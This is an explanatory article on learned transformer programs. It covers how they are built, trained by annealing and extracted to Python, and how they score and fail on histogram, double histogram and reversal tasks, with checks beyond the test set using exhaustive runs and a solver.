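# How well learned transformer programs perform on algorithmic and language tasks

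## How a transformer program is built, trained and scored

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A trained transformer consists of a great many numbers, called weights, and nobody can simply read off from them what procedure the network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, usually work backwards by hand from a finished network and seldom reach a complete description. A transformer program is a small transformer whose designers restrict it so tightly during training that a script can afterwards translate it exactly into Python code, which avoids the work of reverse-engineering it by hand. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) introduced the method in *Learning Transformer Programs*. How much a network can still learn under these restrictions varies a great deal from task to task.

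This line of work began with *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021), which introduced RASP, a small programming language with an operation for each transformer component. *Learning Transformer Programs even better* (Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, 2024), by a student team, repeated the 2023 experiments with a wider search and added a whole-number addition task. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changed the attention modules and the training scheme. The most demanding evaluation is in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026), which retrained 2,160 models and checked selected programs well beyond their test sets. Two other papers obtain programs differently. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary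 trained transformers, and *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses a related language called C-RASP.

### The constraints

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words or, in most of the tasks here, single letters, digits or brackets. Each token enters as a vector that encodes its identity and position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all the others and returns an average of the values, weighted towards the positions whose keys match best. Each layer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream, and a classifier turns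 the final vector into an answer.

In a standard transformer, every head can read a blend of everything in the residual stream and add another blend to it, which makes the flow of information hard to trace. Friedman and colleagues therefore divide the stream into named variables that never mix. The stream starts with two, `tokens` and `positions`. Each is categorical, meaning it takes one of k possible values (k is its cardinality), and occupies k slots of its own, with a 1 in one slot and 0 in the rest. A head can use only one variable each for its query, key and value, and its output becomes a new variable in new slots. With L layers of H categorical heads each, the final vector at every position is (2 + L × H) × k numbers long.

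The heads must also follow rules that a person could write down. Each categorical head has a predicate, a learned rule that matches each query value to exactly one key value, though several query values may share the same key value. The predicate can be written as a k × k grid of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row. The head selects one matching position and copies the value variable from it. If several positions match, it selects the closest; if none does, it uses the first token, which marks the start of the sequence. Allowing only one match per row keeps the code short, but it makes a comparison like "less than" awkward, since a query of 5 would have to match 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. When Friedman and colleagues removed this restriction in preliminary experiments, accuracy was similar but the programs were harder to understand.

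A head that copies from one position cannot count, so a second kind, the numerical head, adds up a number over all matching positions. It uses the same sort of predicate and returns zero where nothing matches. The input supplies a numerical variable, `ones`, that equals 1 everywhere. A head that matches each token with identical tokens and sums `ones` therefore returns the number of times each token occurs. For "hello", it returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. RASP has the same operation under the name `selector_width`. The sums are whole numbers with a known maximum, which is the input length for a head that adds up ones and the square of that length for a head that adds up the outputs of such a head. This maximum makes it possible to write out the next module in full.

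The next module, the feed-forward layer, acts as a lookup table. It reads two variables at the same position, either both categorical or both numerical, and returns one categorical value. With k = 8, two categorical inputs have 64 combinations, so the layer can be converted to code by running it on all 64 and recording the outputs.

Only the final classifier stays continuous. For each possible answer, it adds up learned real-valued weights attached to the variables, and the program outputs the answer with the largest total. In their conference slides, Friedman and colleagues describe the whole program as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous feature classifier. The Python file therefore comes with a table of weights, which can cause errors even when the code is correct. Lee and colleagues traced several wrong answers to this last step, after the discrete part had counted correctly.

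### Annealing and extraction

The 2023 method trains probabilities over a program's discrete choices, such as whether a head reads `tokens` or `positions`. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, improves weights in many small steps, so it can't switch directly from one choice to another. Trying every option is also impractical, since a single predicate with k = 10 has ten billion possible settings. Early in training, a head may read a mixture of mostly `tokens` and some `positions`. A temperature controls how blended the mixtures are. In a process called annealing, the training script lowers the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01, by a constant factor at every step. By the end, the mixtures are almost pure choices.

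At the end, the script fixes every choice to its most probable option and writes the result as Python. Each predicate becomes a function with a branch for each group of query values, and each feed-forward layer becomes a list of cases. The best 2023 programs ranged from 324 lines for a counting task to 9,975 for a bracket task, and automatic pruning cut these two to 160 and 892 lines. Programs this long can be hard to read, and Oosterlaar and colleagues found the flow of information in the programs they tried to analyse too hard to follow on a large scale.

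One training run yields three things to score. The soft model is the network during training, when its choices are still weighted mixtures. The hard model is the same network after each choice has collapsed to one option. The extracted program is the Python code. The hard model and the program should agree by construction, but Lee and colleagues score them separately rather than assume it. The soft model's score is poor evidence of how well the program performs, because later layers may have adapted to mixtures that disappear once the choices are fixed. In one of their addition runs, the soft model's accuracy peaked at epoch 71 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when it answered 90.50% of test inputs entirely correctly. The program extracted from that checkpoint got only 14.16% right. Under the default schedule for a 500-epoch run, the temperature would still have been about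 1.3 at that point, so the network's choices were far from discrete. Training to the end raised the program's score to 56.12%, still far below the soft model's peak.

### The smallest program, step by step

The simplest transformer program in the 2023 paper has two layers with one categorical head each and no feed-forward layers. Its task is a toy form of in-context learning. The input alternates letters and digits and ends with a letter, and the model must output the digit that followed that letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The task uses four letters and four digits, sequences have up to ten tokens, and heads cannot attend to later tokens.

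In the learned program, the first head uses `positions` for both query and key. Its predicate matches each position with the one before it, and the head copies the token found there. The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key, so a query of "a" matches a position that comes right after an "a". The head then copies the token at that position, which is the correct digit.

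| Position | Token | First head: previous token | Second head: token copied | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | start marker | start marker (no match) | unknown |
| 2 | 1 | a | start marker (no match) | none required |
| 3 | b | 1 | start marker (no match) | unknown |
| 4 | 2 | b | start marker (no match) | none required |
| 5 | b | 2 | 2 (from position 4) | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | start marker (no match) | none required |
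| 7 | a | 2 | 1 (from position 2) | 1 |

The fallback to the start marker gives the classifier a clear signal that the letter is new. Interpretability researchers had already found this two-step pattern in standard transformers and named it an induction head. The extracted code also has a small flaw. In the first head's predicate, position 9 matches position 0 when it should match position 8. This doesn't affect the output, and so wouldn't show up in an accuracy score, because position 9 is the last one and no later position reads from it.

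Friedman and colleagues report perfect accuracy on held-out inputs. They trained five models and kept the one with the lowest test loss, which makes the result a little generous because they used the test set to choose the model. This hardly matters for a program this small, because anyone can check its logic by reading it. Lai-Dang and colleagues report that the baseline program for this task has 107 lines and also reaches 100% accuracy.

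### Seven tasks and a protocol

Most of the evidence on transformer programs comes from seven algorithmic tasks that Weiss and colleagues devised to illustrate RASP. In each task, the model must give an output at every position.

| Task | Required output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The input backwards | abbc → cbba |
| Histogram | For each token, how often it occurs | abbc → 1221 |
| Double histogram | For each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does | abbc → 2112 |
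| Sorting | The input in ascending order | cbab → abbc |
| Frequency ranking | Each distinct token once, most frequent first, ties in order of first appearance | abbc → bac |
| Dyck-1 | For each prefix: balanced (T), incomplete but still valid (P) or invalid (F) |()) → PTPTF |
| Dyck-2 | The same with two types of bracket | ({})(} → PPPTPF |

The student reproduction added two addition tasks, one with letters that mark each digit's place and one without, and the 2026 audit covers all nine tasks. For named-entity recognition and text classification, which use real text, the 2023 team replaced the fixed token codes with learned word embeddings.

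The 2023 protocol calls for 20,000 distinct random inputs per task, with 16,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. For the bracket tasks, half of the inputs begin with a valid string, because purely random bracket strings tend to become invalid almost immediately. Friedman and colleagues tried two or three layers, four or eight heads per layer (half categorical, half numerical) and two or four feed-forward modules per layer. They trained each of these eight configurations from five random seeds for 250 epochs, picked the model with the best validation accuracy and reported its test accuracy. A published figure therefore comes from the best of about forty runs. It shows that the method can find such a program, but it is a poor guide to how well a single run will do. In the 2026 audit, double histogram baselines got between 32.0% and 97.5% of inputs fully correct, depending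 on the seed. Oosterlaar and colleagues also noticed that the best histogram model has one layer, although the stated search covered only two and three.

In the paper, most tasks have a maximum length of 8 and a vocabulary of 8, and both numbers include markers. Lee and colleagues explain that sorting and reversal inputs have a start and an end marker, which leaves at most six ordinary values drawn from five symbols. Histogram and ranking inputs have only the start marker, which leaves up to seven values drawn from six symbols. A Dyck input of length 16 has fifteen brackets and a start marker.

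Five symbols at lengths one to six give only 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,530 possible inputs, fewer than the 20,000 distinct samples the protocol requires. If the 2023 sorting and reversal models used the same inputs, their training cannot have followed the protocol exactly, and the training set probably contained a large share of all possible inputs. High test accuracy on these two tasks would then be weaker evidence that the program implements a general method.

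### Two ways to count a mistake

Token accuracy is the share of output positions that are correct, and the 2023 figures for the seven tasks all use it. Sequence accuracy is the share of inputs for which every scored position is correct. It is stricter and usually more relevant, because one wrong entry makes a sorted list wrong.

The best Dyck-2 model in Lee and colleagues' main training grid has a token accuracy of 99.35%, with fifteen labels per input. If label errors were independent, about 91% of inputs (0.9935¹⁵) would be fully correct. The measured sequence accuracy is 95.75%, so the errors must cluster. An average of about 0.1 labels per input are wrong (15 × 0.0065), and all of these errors fall in 4.25% of the inputs, so each failed answer has about 2.3 wrong labels on average. That is plausible for brackets, where one missed mismatch can make the labels of several later prefixes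 wrong.

The same token accuracy can correspond to a wide range of sequence accuracies. If each answer has fifteen labels and 99.35% of all labels are correct, sequence accuracy could be as low as 90.25%, if every error fell in a different answer, or as high as 99.35%, if the errors filled whole answers. The range widens at lower token accuracies. On the three hardest tasks in the audit, ranking and the two forms of addition, token accuracies were between 75% and 92%, while sequence accuracies were between 3% and 40%.

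Scores leave out padding, but in ranking and addition the unused positions after a short answer contain a filler symbol, which the inherited scoring code for the neural models counts. Part of the token accuracy on those tasks therefore comes from positions outside the answer.

### Checking beyond the test set

A program with perfect sequence accuracy on a test set can still fail on inputs outside it. The histogram task has 335,922 possible inputs at the standard size, and six of them consist of one value repeated seven times. A uniform random draw of 2,000 inputs has about a 3.5% chance of including any of these six. One of Lee and colleagues' histogram programs scored perfectly on its sampled test but failed on one of them.

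An exhaustive check runs the model on every input up to a stated length and compares each answer with the right one, so the score doesn't depend on which inputs were sampled. The audit did this with hard models for histogram (all 335,922 inputs) and sorting (all 19,530). Passing is as good as a proof that the program is correct up to that length, but it may still fail on an input one symbol longer.

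The alternative is to use a solver. Lee and colleagues used an existing verification framework that translates the hard model and the task definition into logical constraints and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. Z3 searches for an input of a given length that leads to a wrong answer. If it proposes one, the researchers run the extracted Python program on that input and count it as a counterexample only if the program's answer is actually wrong. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the program is correct at that length, provided that the translation was faithful. If Z3 times out, the program's correctness at that length remains unknown. The solver was not always faster than testing every input. For a double histogram program, it took about 100 minutes at a total length of seven and had not finished after eight hours at length eight,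 so the researchers ran the Python code on all 279,936 inputs of that length instead.

These checks do not show why a trained program fails. There may be no program within the constraints that can do the task, or training may have missed one that exists. To distinguish these cases, Lee and colleagues hand-wrote reference programs from the same restricted modules for tasks including reversal, sorting, ranking and both bracket tasks. A correct reference program shows that a solution exists for inputs up to a given size, but not that it is the smallest possible. It may also need more layers or larger lookup tables than the trained models had. For example, the reference program for Dyck-1 uses six layers, while the 2023 search stopped at three.

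## Counting: histogram and double histogram

In the histogram task, the answer at each position is how often the value there occurs in the input, so the correct output for [1, 5, 1, 2] is [2, 1, 2, 1]. In double histogram, the answer is how many distinct values have that same count, so the correct output for the same input is [1, 2, 1, 2], because one value occurs twice and two values occur once. Transformer programs learn histogram easily, apart from some rare inputs, but they learn double histogram well in only some training runs.

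### The counting head

A single numerical head can do all the counting that histogram requires. Lee and colleagues print the relevant lines from one of their trained programs. With simpler names, the code looks like this:

```python
def same_value(query, key):
    if query == "4":
        return key == "4"
    # further branches handle the other symbols

matches = select(tokens, tokens, same_value)
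count = aggregate_sum(matches, ones)
```

At a position that holds a 4, `select` marks every position that holds a 4, and `aggregate_sum` adds 1 for each mark. Friedman and colleagues show the same kind of head in a double histogram program, where the predicate matches each digit from 0 to 5 with itself.

The head returns a number, which the final classifier must convert into a label. For each label, the classifier multiplies the count by a learned weight, and the program's other variables can add a constant. This is enough to pick out an exact count. Suppose label ℓ scores 2ℓc − ℓ² when the count is c. This equals c² − (c − ℓ)², which is highest when ℓ = c. For a count of 3, labels 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8.

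Scores on this task are close to perfect everywhere because it needs so little machinery. The best 2023 model had one layer with four heads and reached 100% token accuracy. Oosterlaar and colleagues also got 100% with the smallest model they tried, which has one layer and two heads. Lai-Dang and colleagues reran the 2023 method and got 99.94%. Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues got 99.95% in *Reproduction Blog*, another student project. In the 2026 audit, the best model had 100% token and sequence accuracy on sampled tests.

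### Seven copies of 4

Using the solver, Lee and colleagues found that one histogram program with a perfect test score fails on an input of seven 4s. It returns 6 at every position instead of 7. The input is no longer than the training inputs and contains no new symbols.

The counting head works correctly here and returns 7 at every position. The error comes from the classifier, whose weight table has columns only for labels 1 to 6 because no training example had a count of seven. In the scoring formula above, a count of 7 would give label 5 a score of 45, label 6 a score of 48 and label 7 a score of 49. Without a column for label 7, the program would choose label 6.

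Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs contain a count of seven, so a training set of 16,000 examples can easily lack one. If the data generator drew uniformly from all possible inputs, about three in four training sets of this size would contain none of the six.

Lee and colleagues also ran a second histogram model, with the same configuration but a different seed, on every possible input. It got 42 of them wrong.

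| Highest count in the input | Possible inputs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 335,700 | 0 |
| 6 | 216 | 36 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |
| All inputs | 335,922 | 42 |

The model fails on 42 of 335,922 inputs, or about one in 8,000. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would contain 0.25 failures on average, and the model would get a perfect score on about 78% of such tests.

The missing label accounts for only six of the 42 failures. In the other 36, the correct answer at the repeated value is 6, which the classifier had a label for. A shortage of training examples is a likely cause. Of the 216 inputs with a highest count of six, six have six identical values and 210 have six copies of one value plus one other value (6 × 5 × 7). A uniform training set of 16,000 would contain about ten of these 216 inputs, giving the classifier few examples for learning to distinguish a count of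 six from a count of five.

The total of 36 failures may also help explain their cause. For any one symbol, exactly 36 inputs contain it six times, one of length six and 35 of length seven. The model may therefore have failed whenever one symbol appeared six times, but been correct when any of the other five did. Other combinations of failures could add up to 36, but this explanation would fit the shortage of examples, since a training set would contain only one or two such inputs per symbol.

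### Repairing the histogram program

Lee and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the training data while keeping the model the same size. They drew 55% of the examples at random as before and built the other 45% to have high counts. Of the built examples, 60% had the same value in every position. In the rest, one value filled at least half of the positions. The new data included the label 7, which had been missing, and many more examples with a count of 6.

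They then retrained the whole model from five seeds. All five hard models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

Lee and colleagues also traced how one retrained program now responds to an input of seven copies of 4. Its first count is still 7. A later numerical head adds up the counts at the seven positions and gets 49. The classifier combines these two numbers with its other variables as follows.

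| Contribution to the score | Label 6 | Label 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of counts, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| All other variables | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The plain count favours label 6, but the sum of counts reverses this. For a value that appears six times, the count would be 6 and the sum would be 36 if the later head again added up only the counts of that value's copies. With the other contributions unchanged, label 6 would then score about 25.9 and label 7 about 17.7, so the classifier would again choose correctly. The earlier, faulty programs already contained both counting operations, so the retrained program did not need a new way to count. However, retraining changed other components as well as the classifier's weights.

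The retrained classifier has labels only up to 7, so the original error would return if a value appeared eight times, even in a model with room for the extra position.

### From counts to double histogram

Double histogram takes a second round of counting. Weiss and colleagues wrote a short RASP solution that counts how often each value occurs and marks each value's first occurrence. At each position, it then counts the marked positions that have the same count. The marks ensure that each distinct value is counted only once.

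A transformer program cannot easily copy this solution, because its predicates test whether two values match and cannot directly test whether one position comes before another. Division avoids the problem. If d distinct values each occur c times, they fill c × d positions, so dividing the number of positions that share a count by that count gives d, the answer.

| Step | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
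| Count of this value | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Positions with the same count | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second row divided by first | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

This method fits within two layers. In the first layer, a numerical head counts each value and a lookup table turns the count into a categorical variable. In the second, another numerical head matches equal counts and adds one for each match. A final lookup table takes the two numbers and returns their quotient.

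The learned programs are longer and less direct. The best 2023 program has three layers, each with four heads and two feed-forward modules, and is 1,309 lines of Python, or 423 after pruning. In a piece of one such program shown by Friedman and colleagues, a head counts each value, and a lookup table then returns 4 for a count of 0 or 1 and 0 for any higher count. The classifier treats a 0 as evidence that the answer is 1 or 2, and a 4 as evidence that the answer is more than 1.

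This rule of thumb works because the inputs are short. Among seven positions, up to six values can occur once, but at most three can occur twice, two three times, and one four times or more. A value's own count therefore narrows down the answer but often doesn't determine it. Across all inputs with seven values, always answering 1 would get about 37% of positions right, and the best rule based only on each value's own count would get about 55% right.

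Lai-Dang and colleagues print parts of a weaker baseline program that they trained with the original method. Two of its second-layer heads match positions with other positions. For example, one matches position 1 with position 2 and position 3 with position 5. The order of the input doesn't matter for this task, since shuffling the values only shuffles the answers in the same way. Heads like these may pick up useful hints about the other values, but the two-layer method above doesn't use them.

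### Why the published scores disagree

Published scores for the unmodified method on double histogram range from 64% to almost 100%. Menon and Beloglazov report the highest score in *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs*, where they used the original method as the baseline for their own additions. All scores in this table are for the standard input size.

| Study | Score (%) | Metric | Runs behind the score |
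|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 98.40 | Token accuracy | Best of about 40 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | 66.78 | Labelled "accuracy", on the 2023 benchmark | Rerun as a baseline |
| Sochirca and colleagues | 64.11 | Labelled "accuracy", on the 2023 benchmark | Rerun with the best 2023 configuration |
| Lee and colleagues | 98.41 | Token accuracy (sequence accuracy 97.45) | Best of 240 |
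| Menon and Beloglazov | 99.88 | Described as sequence accuracy | One shared seed |

The choice of metric explains little of this gap. For the best audited model, sequence accuracy is about one percentage point lower than token accuracy. The two are close because values that occur equally often share the same answer, so one mistake tends to repeat at several positions. If every input had seven values, the audited scores would imply about four wrong positions in each wrong sequence.

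The 99.88% figure is hard to interpret. Menon and Beloglazov describe their metric as exact-match sequence accuracy, but their scores look more like token accuracies. They report 72.95% on frequency ranking, where the best audited baseline has a token accuracy of 82.89% and a sequence accuracy of only 16.45%. They also say they use the 2023 benchmark, but they describe double histogram as joining two histograms from separate slices of the input, which is not the 2023 task.

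Random seeds better explain the gap, because the audit's baselines ranged from 32.0% to 97.5%. With a range that wide, a study that trains a single model may report a score almost anywhere in it, while keeping the best of dozens of models will give a score near the top.

Sochirca and colleagues got only 64.11% accuracy using the number of layers, heads and feed-forward modules that the 2023 paper lists as best. They suggested that the original team might have adjusted other settings without reporting it, but the spread in the audit is enough to explain the difference. More data did not help, as accuracy stayed between 63% and 68% with datasets from 5,000 to 100,000 examples. That is not far above the 55% achievable from each value's own count, so these models probably learned some useful clues but not the full method. On inputs of up to twice the length, which should be harder, Sochirca and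 colleagues got 81.74% in one experiment and 70.97% in another. They noted the task's "high sensitivity to randomness".

This instability also makes it hard to judge proposed improvements. Lai-Dang and colleagues report 91.81% for their Adaptive Transformer Programs, 25 points above their own baseline but below the best result of the unmodified method. When Menon and Beloglazov gave the model two extra sources of information about counts at the standard size, accuracy fell from 99.88% to 82.17%. They ran only one seed per condition, so the drop could have come from the additions or from an unlucky run.

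### Accuracy lost during annealing

Lee and colleagues followed five double histogram models through training to see where the differences between seeds arise. The models were large, with four layers that each had 16 heads and eight feed-forward modules. They requested 100,000 examples, with up to eight values each, and controlled how often different maximum counts appeared. Training lasted 300 epochs, with the usual annealing.

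All five models exceeded 99.89% sequence accuracy while they were still soft, but four lost accuracy as the temperature fell. The final programs scored 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100.00%, an average of about 80%.

All five runs used the same architecture and training recipe, and every soft model fitted the task almost perfectly, so too little data or too small a model can't explain the four declines. The successful seed shows that an accurate discrete program exists within the constraints. The difficulty is getting from a good soft model to a good discrete one. In the addition run described earlier, accuracy collapsed when the researchers extracted a program about a seventh of the way through training, but here most runs lost accuracy even though annealing had finished.

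For example, suppose a soft counting head puts 90% of its weight on matching 4 with 4 and 10% on matching 4 with 3. For an input with five 4s and no 3s, it returns 4.5. Later layers can learn to treat 4.5 as a count of five, so the soft model answers correctly. As the head sharpens, its output moves from 4.5 to 5, and the later layers that read it have to adjust. These models have 96 heads and feed-forward modules, all of which sharpen at the same time. If one of them settles on the wrong option late in training, the low temperature makes it hard to switch back.

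The training and test inputs came from the same altered distribution and were not kept separate, so some test inputs may also have appeared in training. This makes the scores a weaker measure of general ability. Lee and colleagues then ran a much stricter check on the program that scored 100%.

### What it costs to verify a program

The solver checked the double histogram program that scored 100% and found no wrong answers at total lengths of up to seven (a start marker and six values). Length seven took about 100 minutes, although it has only 46,656 (6⁶) possible inputs. That is about an eighth of a second per input, even though the solver is meant to avoid testing inputs individually.

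At length eight, the solver ran for eight hours without finishing, but Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 inputs (6⁷) and found no errors there either. The two solver attempts together took more than nine and a half hours for a single program. The team trained ten large models, five for double histogram and five for frequency ranking, in just over 11 hours on a shared machine, though training used graphics processors and the solver did not.

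The program is therefore correct on every input with one to seven values, provided that the solver's translation of it was faithful. Its training data also included inputs with eight values, which this result doesn't cover. There are 1,679,616 possible inputs of that length, five times as many as all the shorter ones combined. Each further value multiplies the number by six, so running the program on every input also soon becomes impractical.

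### Counting without numerical heads

Friedman and colleagues repeated their experiments on all seven tasks with only categorical heads and categorical lookup tables to find out how much the numerical heads matter. They again searched over several configurations and seeds and reported the best model's token accuracy.

| Task | With numerical parts (%) | Categorical only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 83.20 |
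| Double histogram | 98.40 | 55.89 |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69 | 64.13 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 99.99 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.30 | 99.43 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.09 | 99.17 |
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.75 |

Accuracy fell sharply on the three tasks that depend most directly on counting, with the largest drop on double histogram. Accuracy on that task varies greatly with the random seed, but both scores are the best of many runs, so bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 42 points. The lower score, 55.89%, is close to what a rule based only on each value's own count could achieve on full-length inputs.

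Histogram held up better, probably because categorical heads can do a little counting indirectly. A categorical head that matches equal values selects the nearest other copy, or its own position if there is none. If the head copies the position number, a lookup table can compare it with the current position, and the two match only when the value occurs once. Telling three copies from four takes more heads and tables, and the model has a limited number of them.

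The other four tasks stayed above 99%. This is surprising for the bracket tasks, because the natural way to check brackets is to keep a count of those still open. The models must have found other methods that work on nearly all prefixes of up to fifteen brackets. Counting how often each value occurs is also one way to sort, but the categorical models did at least as well without counting. Reversal involves no counting, and its score barely changed.

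## Reversing a sequence

To reverse a sequence, a model only has to move each value to its mirror-image position, which depends on the input's length. A correct transformer program for this fits in three lines. On short inputs, training produces far larger programs that are almost always right, and on longer inputs it usually fails. This makes reversal a good task for studying why training doesn't produce a solution that the constraints allow.

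### The hand-written program

Friedman and colleagues adapted a short solution from the RASP paper. With simpler names, it looks like this:

```python
length = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, key_is_end_marker), positions)
target = length - positions
output = aggregate(select(positions, target, equal), tokens)
```

In the first line, an attention head attends from every position to the end marker and copies the marker's position number. For the input "abcd", the start marker is at position 0 and the end marker is at position 5, so the head returns 5 at every position. The second line subtracts each position from that number. In the third line, another head attends to the resulting position and copies the token there.

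| Position | Token | End marker's position | Target | Token copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | 5 | 5 | end marker |
| 1 | a | 5 | 4 | d |
| 2 | b | 5 | 3 | c |
| 3 | c | 5 | 2 | b |
| 4 | d | 5 | 1 | a |
| 5 | end marker | 5 | 0 | start marker |

Both heads are categorical. The first matches every query value with the end marker, and the second matches each number with itself. Transformer programs have no subtraction, so a lookup table between the two heads has to store the answers. With a cardinality of 16, the table has 256 entries, but only 105 affect the output, one for each position in inputs of one to fourteen values.

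Weiss and colleagues found the length differently in the original RASP version. Their first head takes a variable that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, and averages it over the whole sequence. This gives one divided by the length, which the program inverts to get the length. Categorical heads copy values and cannot average them, so the adapted version uses the end marker instead.

The program needs two layers because the second head uses the length computed by the first to select a position. Standard transformers also seem to need both. When Weiss and colleagues trained them with two layers and one head per layer, average accuracy was 99.9%. With one layer it fell to 23.1%, and adding a second head and widening the network raised it only to 41.2%. In the two-layer model they plotted, the second head attended to exactly the mirror-image positions. The first head favoured the last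 position instead of averaging evenly, so the model had learned a different way to compute the length.

The hand-written program works at any length its variables can represent. Longer inputs need more position numbers and a larger table, but no extra heads or layers. Lee and colleagues' reference program for reversal also has two layers with one categorical head each.

### What training finds on short inputs

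The best 2023 program for reversal has three layers with eight heads each, for a total of 24, though two are enough for the task. Its token accuracy is 99.79%. The program is 1,893 lines long, or 713 after pruning. The best model in the 2026 audit is larger, with four layers of 16 heads and four lookup tables. Its token accuracy is 99.96% and its sequence accuracy is 99.79%, so it gets about four sequences in 2,000 wrong.

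If the test inputs resembled the full set of possible inputs, they had 5.75 values on average, so there were about 0.0023 wrong values per input (5.75 × 0.0004). The share of inputs with an error was about 0.0021, so a failed answer usually had only one wrong value.

In one such failure, the audited program returns [3, 3, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3]. The input is a palindrome, so copying it unchanged would have given the right answer. It is also well within the trained lengths and may have been in the training data, since there are few possible short inputs. The audit confirmed failures on inputs with three and four values but did not trace their cause.

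A likely reason for errors at these lengths is that few inputs have them. Of the 19,530 possible inputs, 15,625 have exactly six values, while only 750 have three or four. One head could reverse every six-value input without finding the length, by matching position 1 with position 6, position 2 with position 5 and so on. That would get 80% of all possible inputs right. The trained programs do better, so they must handle most shorter inputs too, but they could do this with special cases, since 64 heads leave plenty of room for them.

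This shortcut is much less useful when the maximum length is 16. If lengths are spread evenly from one to fourteen values, a fixed mirror is right for only one length in fourteen. This may explain a result that puzzled Oosterlaar and colleagues: reversal did well in their search on short inputs, but models trained on longer ones couldn't even fit their training data.

The rule for choosing between matches may also contribute. To favour the closest match, Friedman and colleagues multiply each of a head's match scores by a factor that depends on distance. In most of their experiments, the factor is 1 for a neighbouring position and falls to 1/N at a distance of N, where N is the maximum length. A position's match with itself also gets a factor of 1/N. This is harmless in the hand-written program, because exactly one position matches, but during training matches are partial. With N = 8, a full-strength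 match with the position itself scores 1/8, so a neighbour that matches at more than an eighth of full strength scores higher.

Reversal depends on the matches that the distance factor weakens most. The first and last values have to move the full length of the input, and the middle value of an odd-length input has to stay where it is. In [3, 1, 3], the program got the middle value wrong, returning its neighbours' value of 3 instead of 1. One example can't establish the cause, but retraining with a different distance factor would be a simple test.

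### Starting from part of the solution

Friedman and colleagues tested more directly why training misses the short program. They set some parameters of a two-layer transformer program by hand to match the solution above, using a vocabulary size and maximum length of 16. They then trained it for 100 epochs to see whether it would learn the rest.

They divided the solution into five components: which variables each of the two heads reads, each head's predicate, and which variables the lookup table reads. The contents of the lookup table and the weights of the final classifier always started at random, so every run had something to learn. Each row below gives the final program's token accuracy in three runs with different seeds.

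| Component that started at random | Run 1 (%) | Run 2 (%) | Run 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 23.2 | 23.6 | 24.1 |
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| First head: variables read | 35.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| First head: predicate | 99.1 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| Lookup table: variables read | 95.1 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| Second head: variables read | 17.1 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| Second head: predicate | 37.9 | 40.3 | 18.5 |

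A program that copied an arbitrary value from the input to every position would get about a fifth of the values right, assuming thirteen symbols and evenly spread lengths. The runs that started entirely at random did little better. With all five components in place, two of the three runs learned the subtraction table and the classifier almost perfectly.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that the model fails if even one attention component starts at random, but succeeds if only the lookup table does. The results fit this well for three of the four attention components, but not for the first head's predicate. When that predicate started at random, one run reached 99.1%, and the worst run, at 78.2%, was only 2.6 points below the worst run with everything set by hand. Three runs per row are too few to tell these two conditions apart.

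Their description of the successful conditions is also a little generous. One of the three runs that started with the full set of components ended at 80.8%, so even a nearly complete solution did not guarantee success. The runs with a random choice of variables for the lookup table were consistent, but none exceeded 95.3%. If errors were independent, a program with 95% token accuracy would get only about half of fourteen-value answers completely right (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49).

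Three runs started from the hand-set solution, except that the second head's choice of variables was random. All three did worse than every run that started entirely at random. This may be because the hand-set predicates suit only the intended method, which leaves the model less freedom to learn rough rules instead.

### Why the missing parts are hard to find

The number of options does not explain which components were hard to learn. The first head can read either `tokens` or `positions` for each of its query, key and value, which gives eight possible settings. Two of them work with the hand-set predicate, because that predicate ignores the query. Eight settings are few enough to train a model with each one, yet gradient descent failed in all three runs.

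The first head's predicate has 16¹⁶ (about 18 billion billion) possible settings, yet training sometimes found a good one. This may be because every row has the same right answer. The head should attend to the end marker whatever the current token, and every training example contains an end marker.

The second head's predicate has just as many settings, but far more of them could work. The lookup table could use any code for "position 4", as long as the predicate decodes it correctly. However, training has to match the table's code to the predicate's while both are still changing. The table usually learned to fit a predicate that was fixed correctly at the start, but no run got above 40.3% when both started at random.

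This suggests that the difficulty could lie in learning several interdependent parts at once. Friedman and colleagues favour the somewhat different explanation that attention layers may be harder to optimise and more likely to get stuck in local minima, which are settings that no small change improves. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the contents of the lookup table were random in every run. A version with the correct table and one attention component left random would show whether attention is hard to learn by itself.

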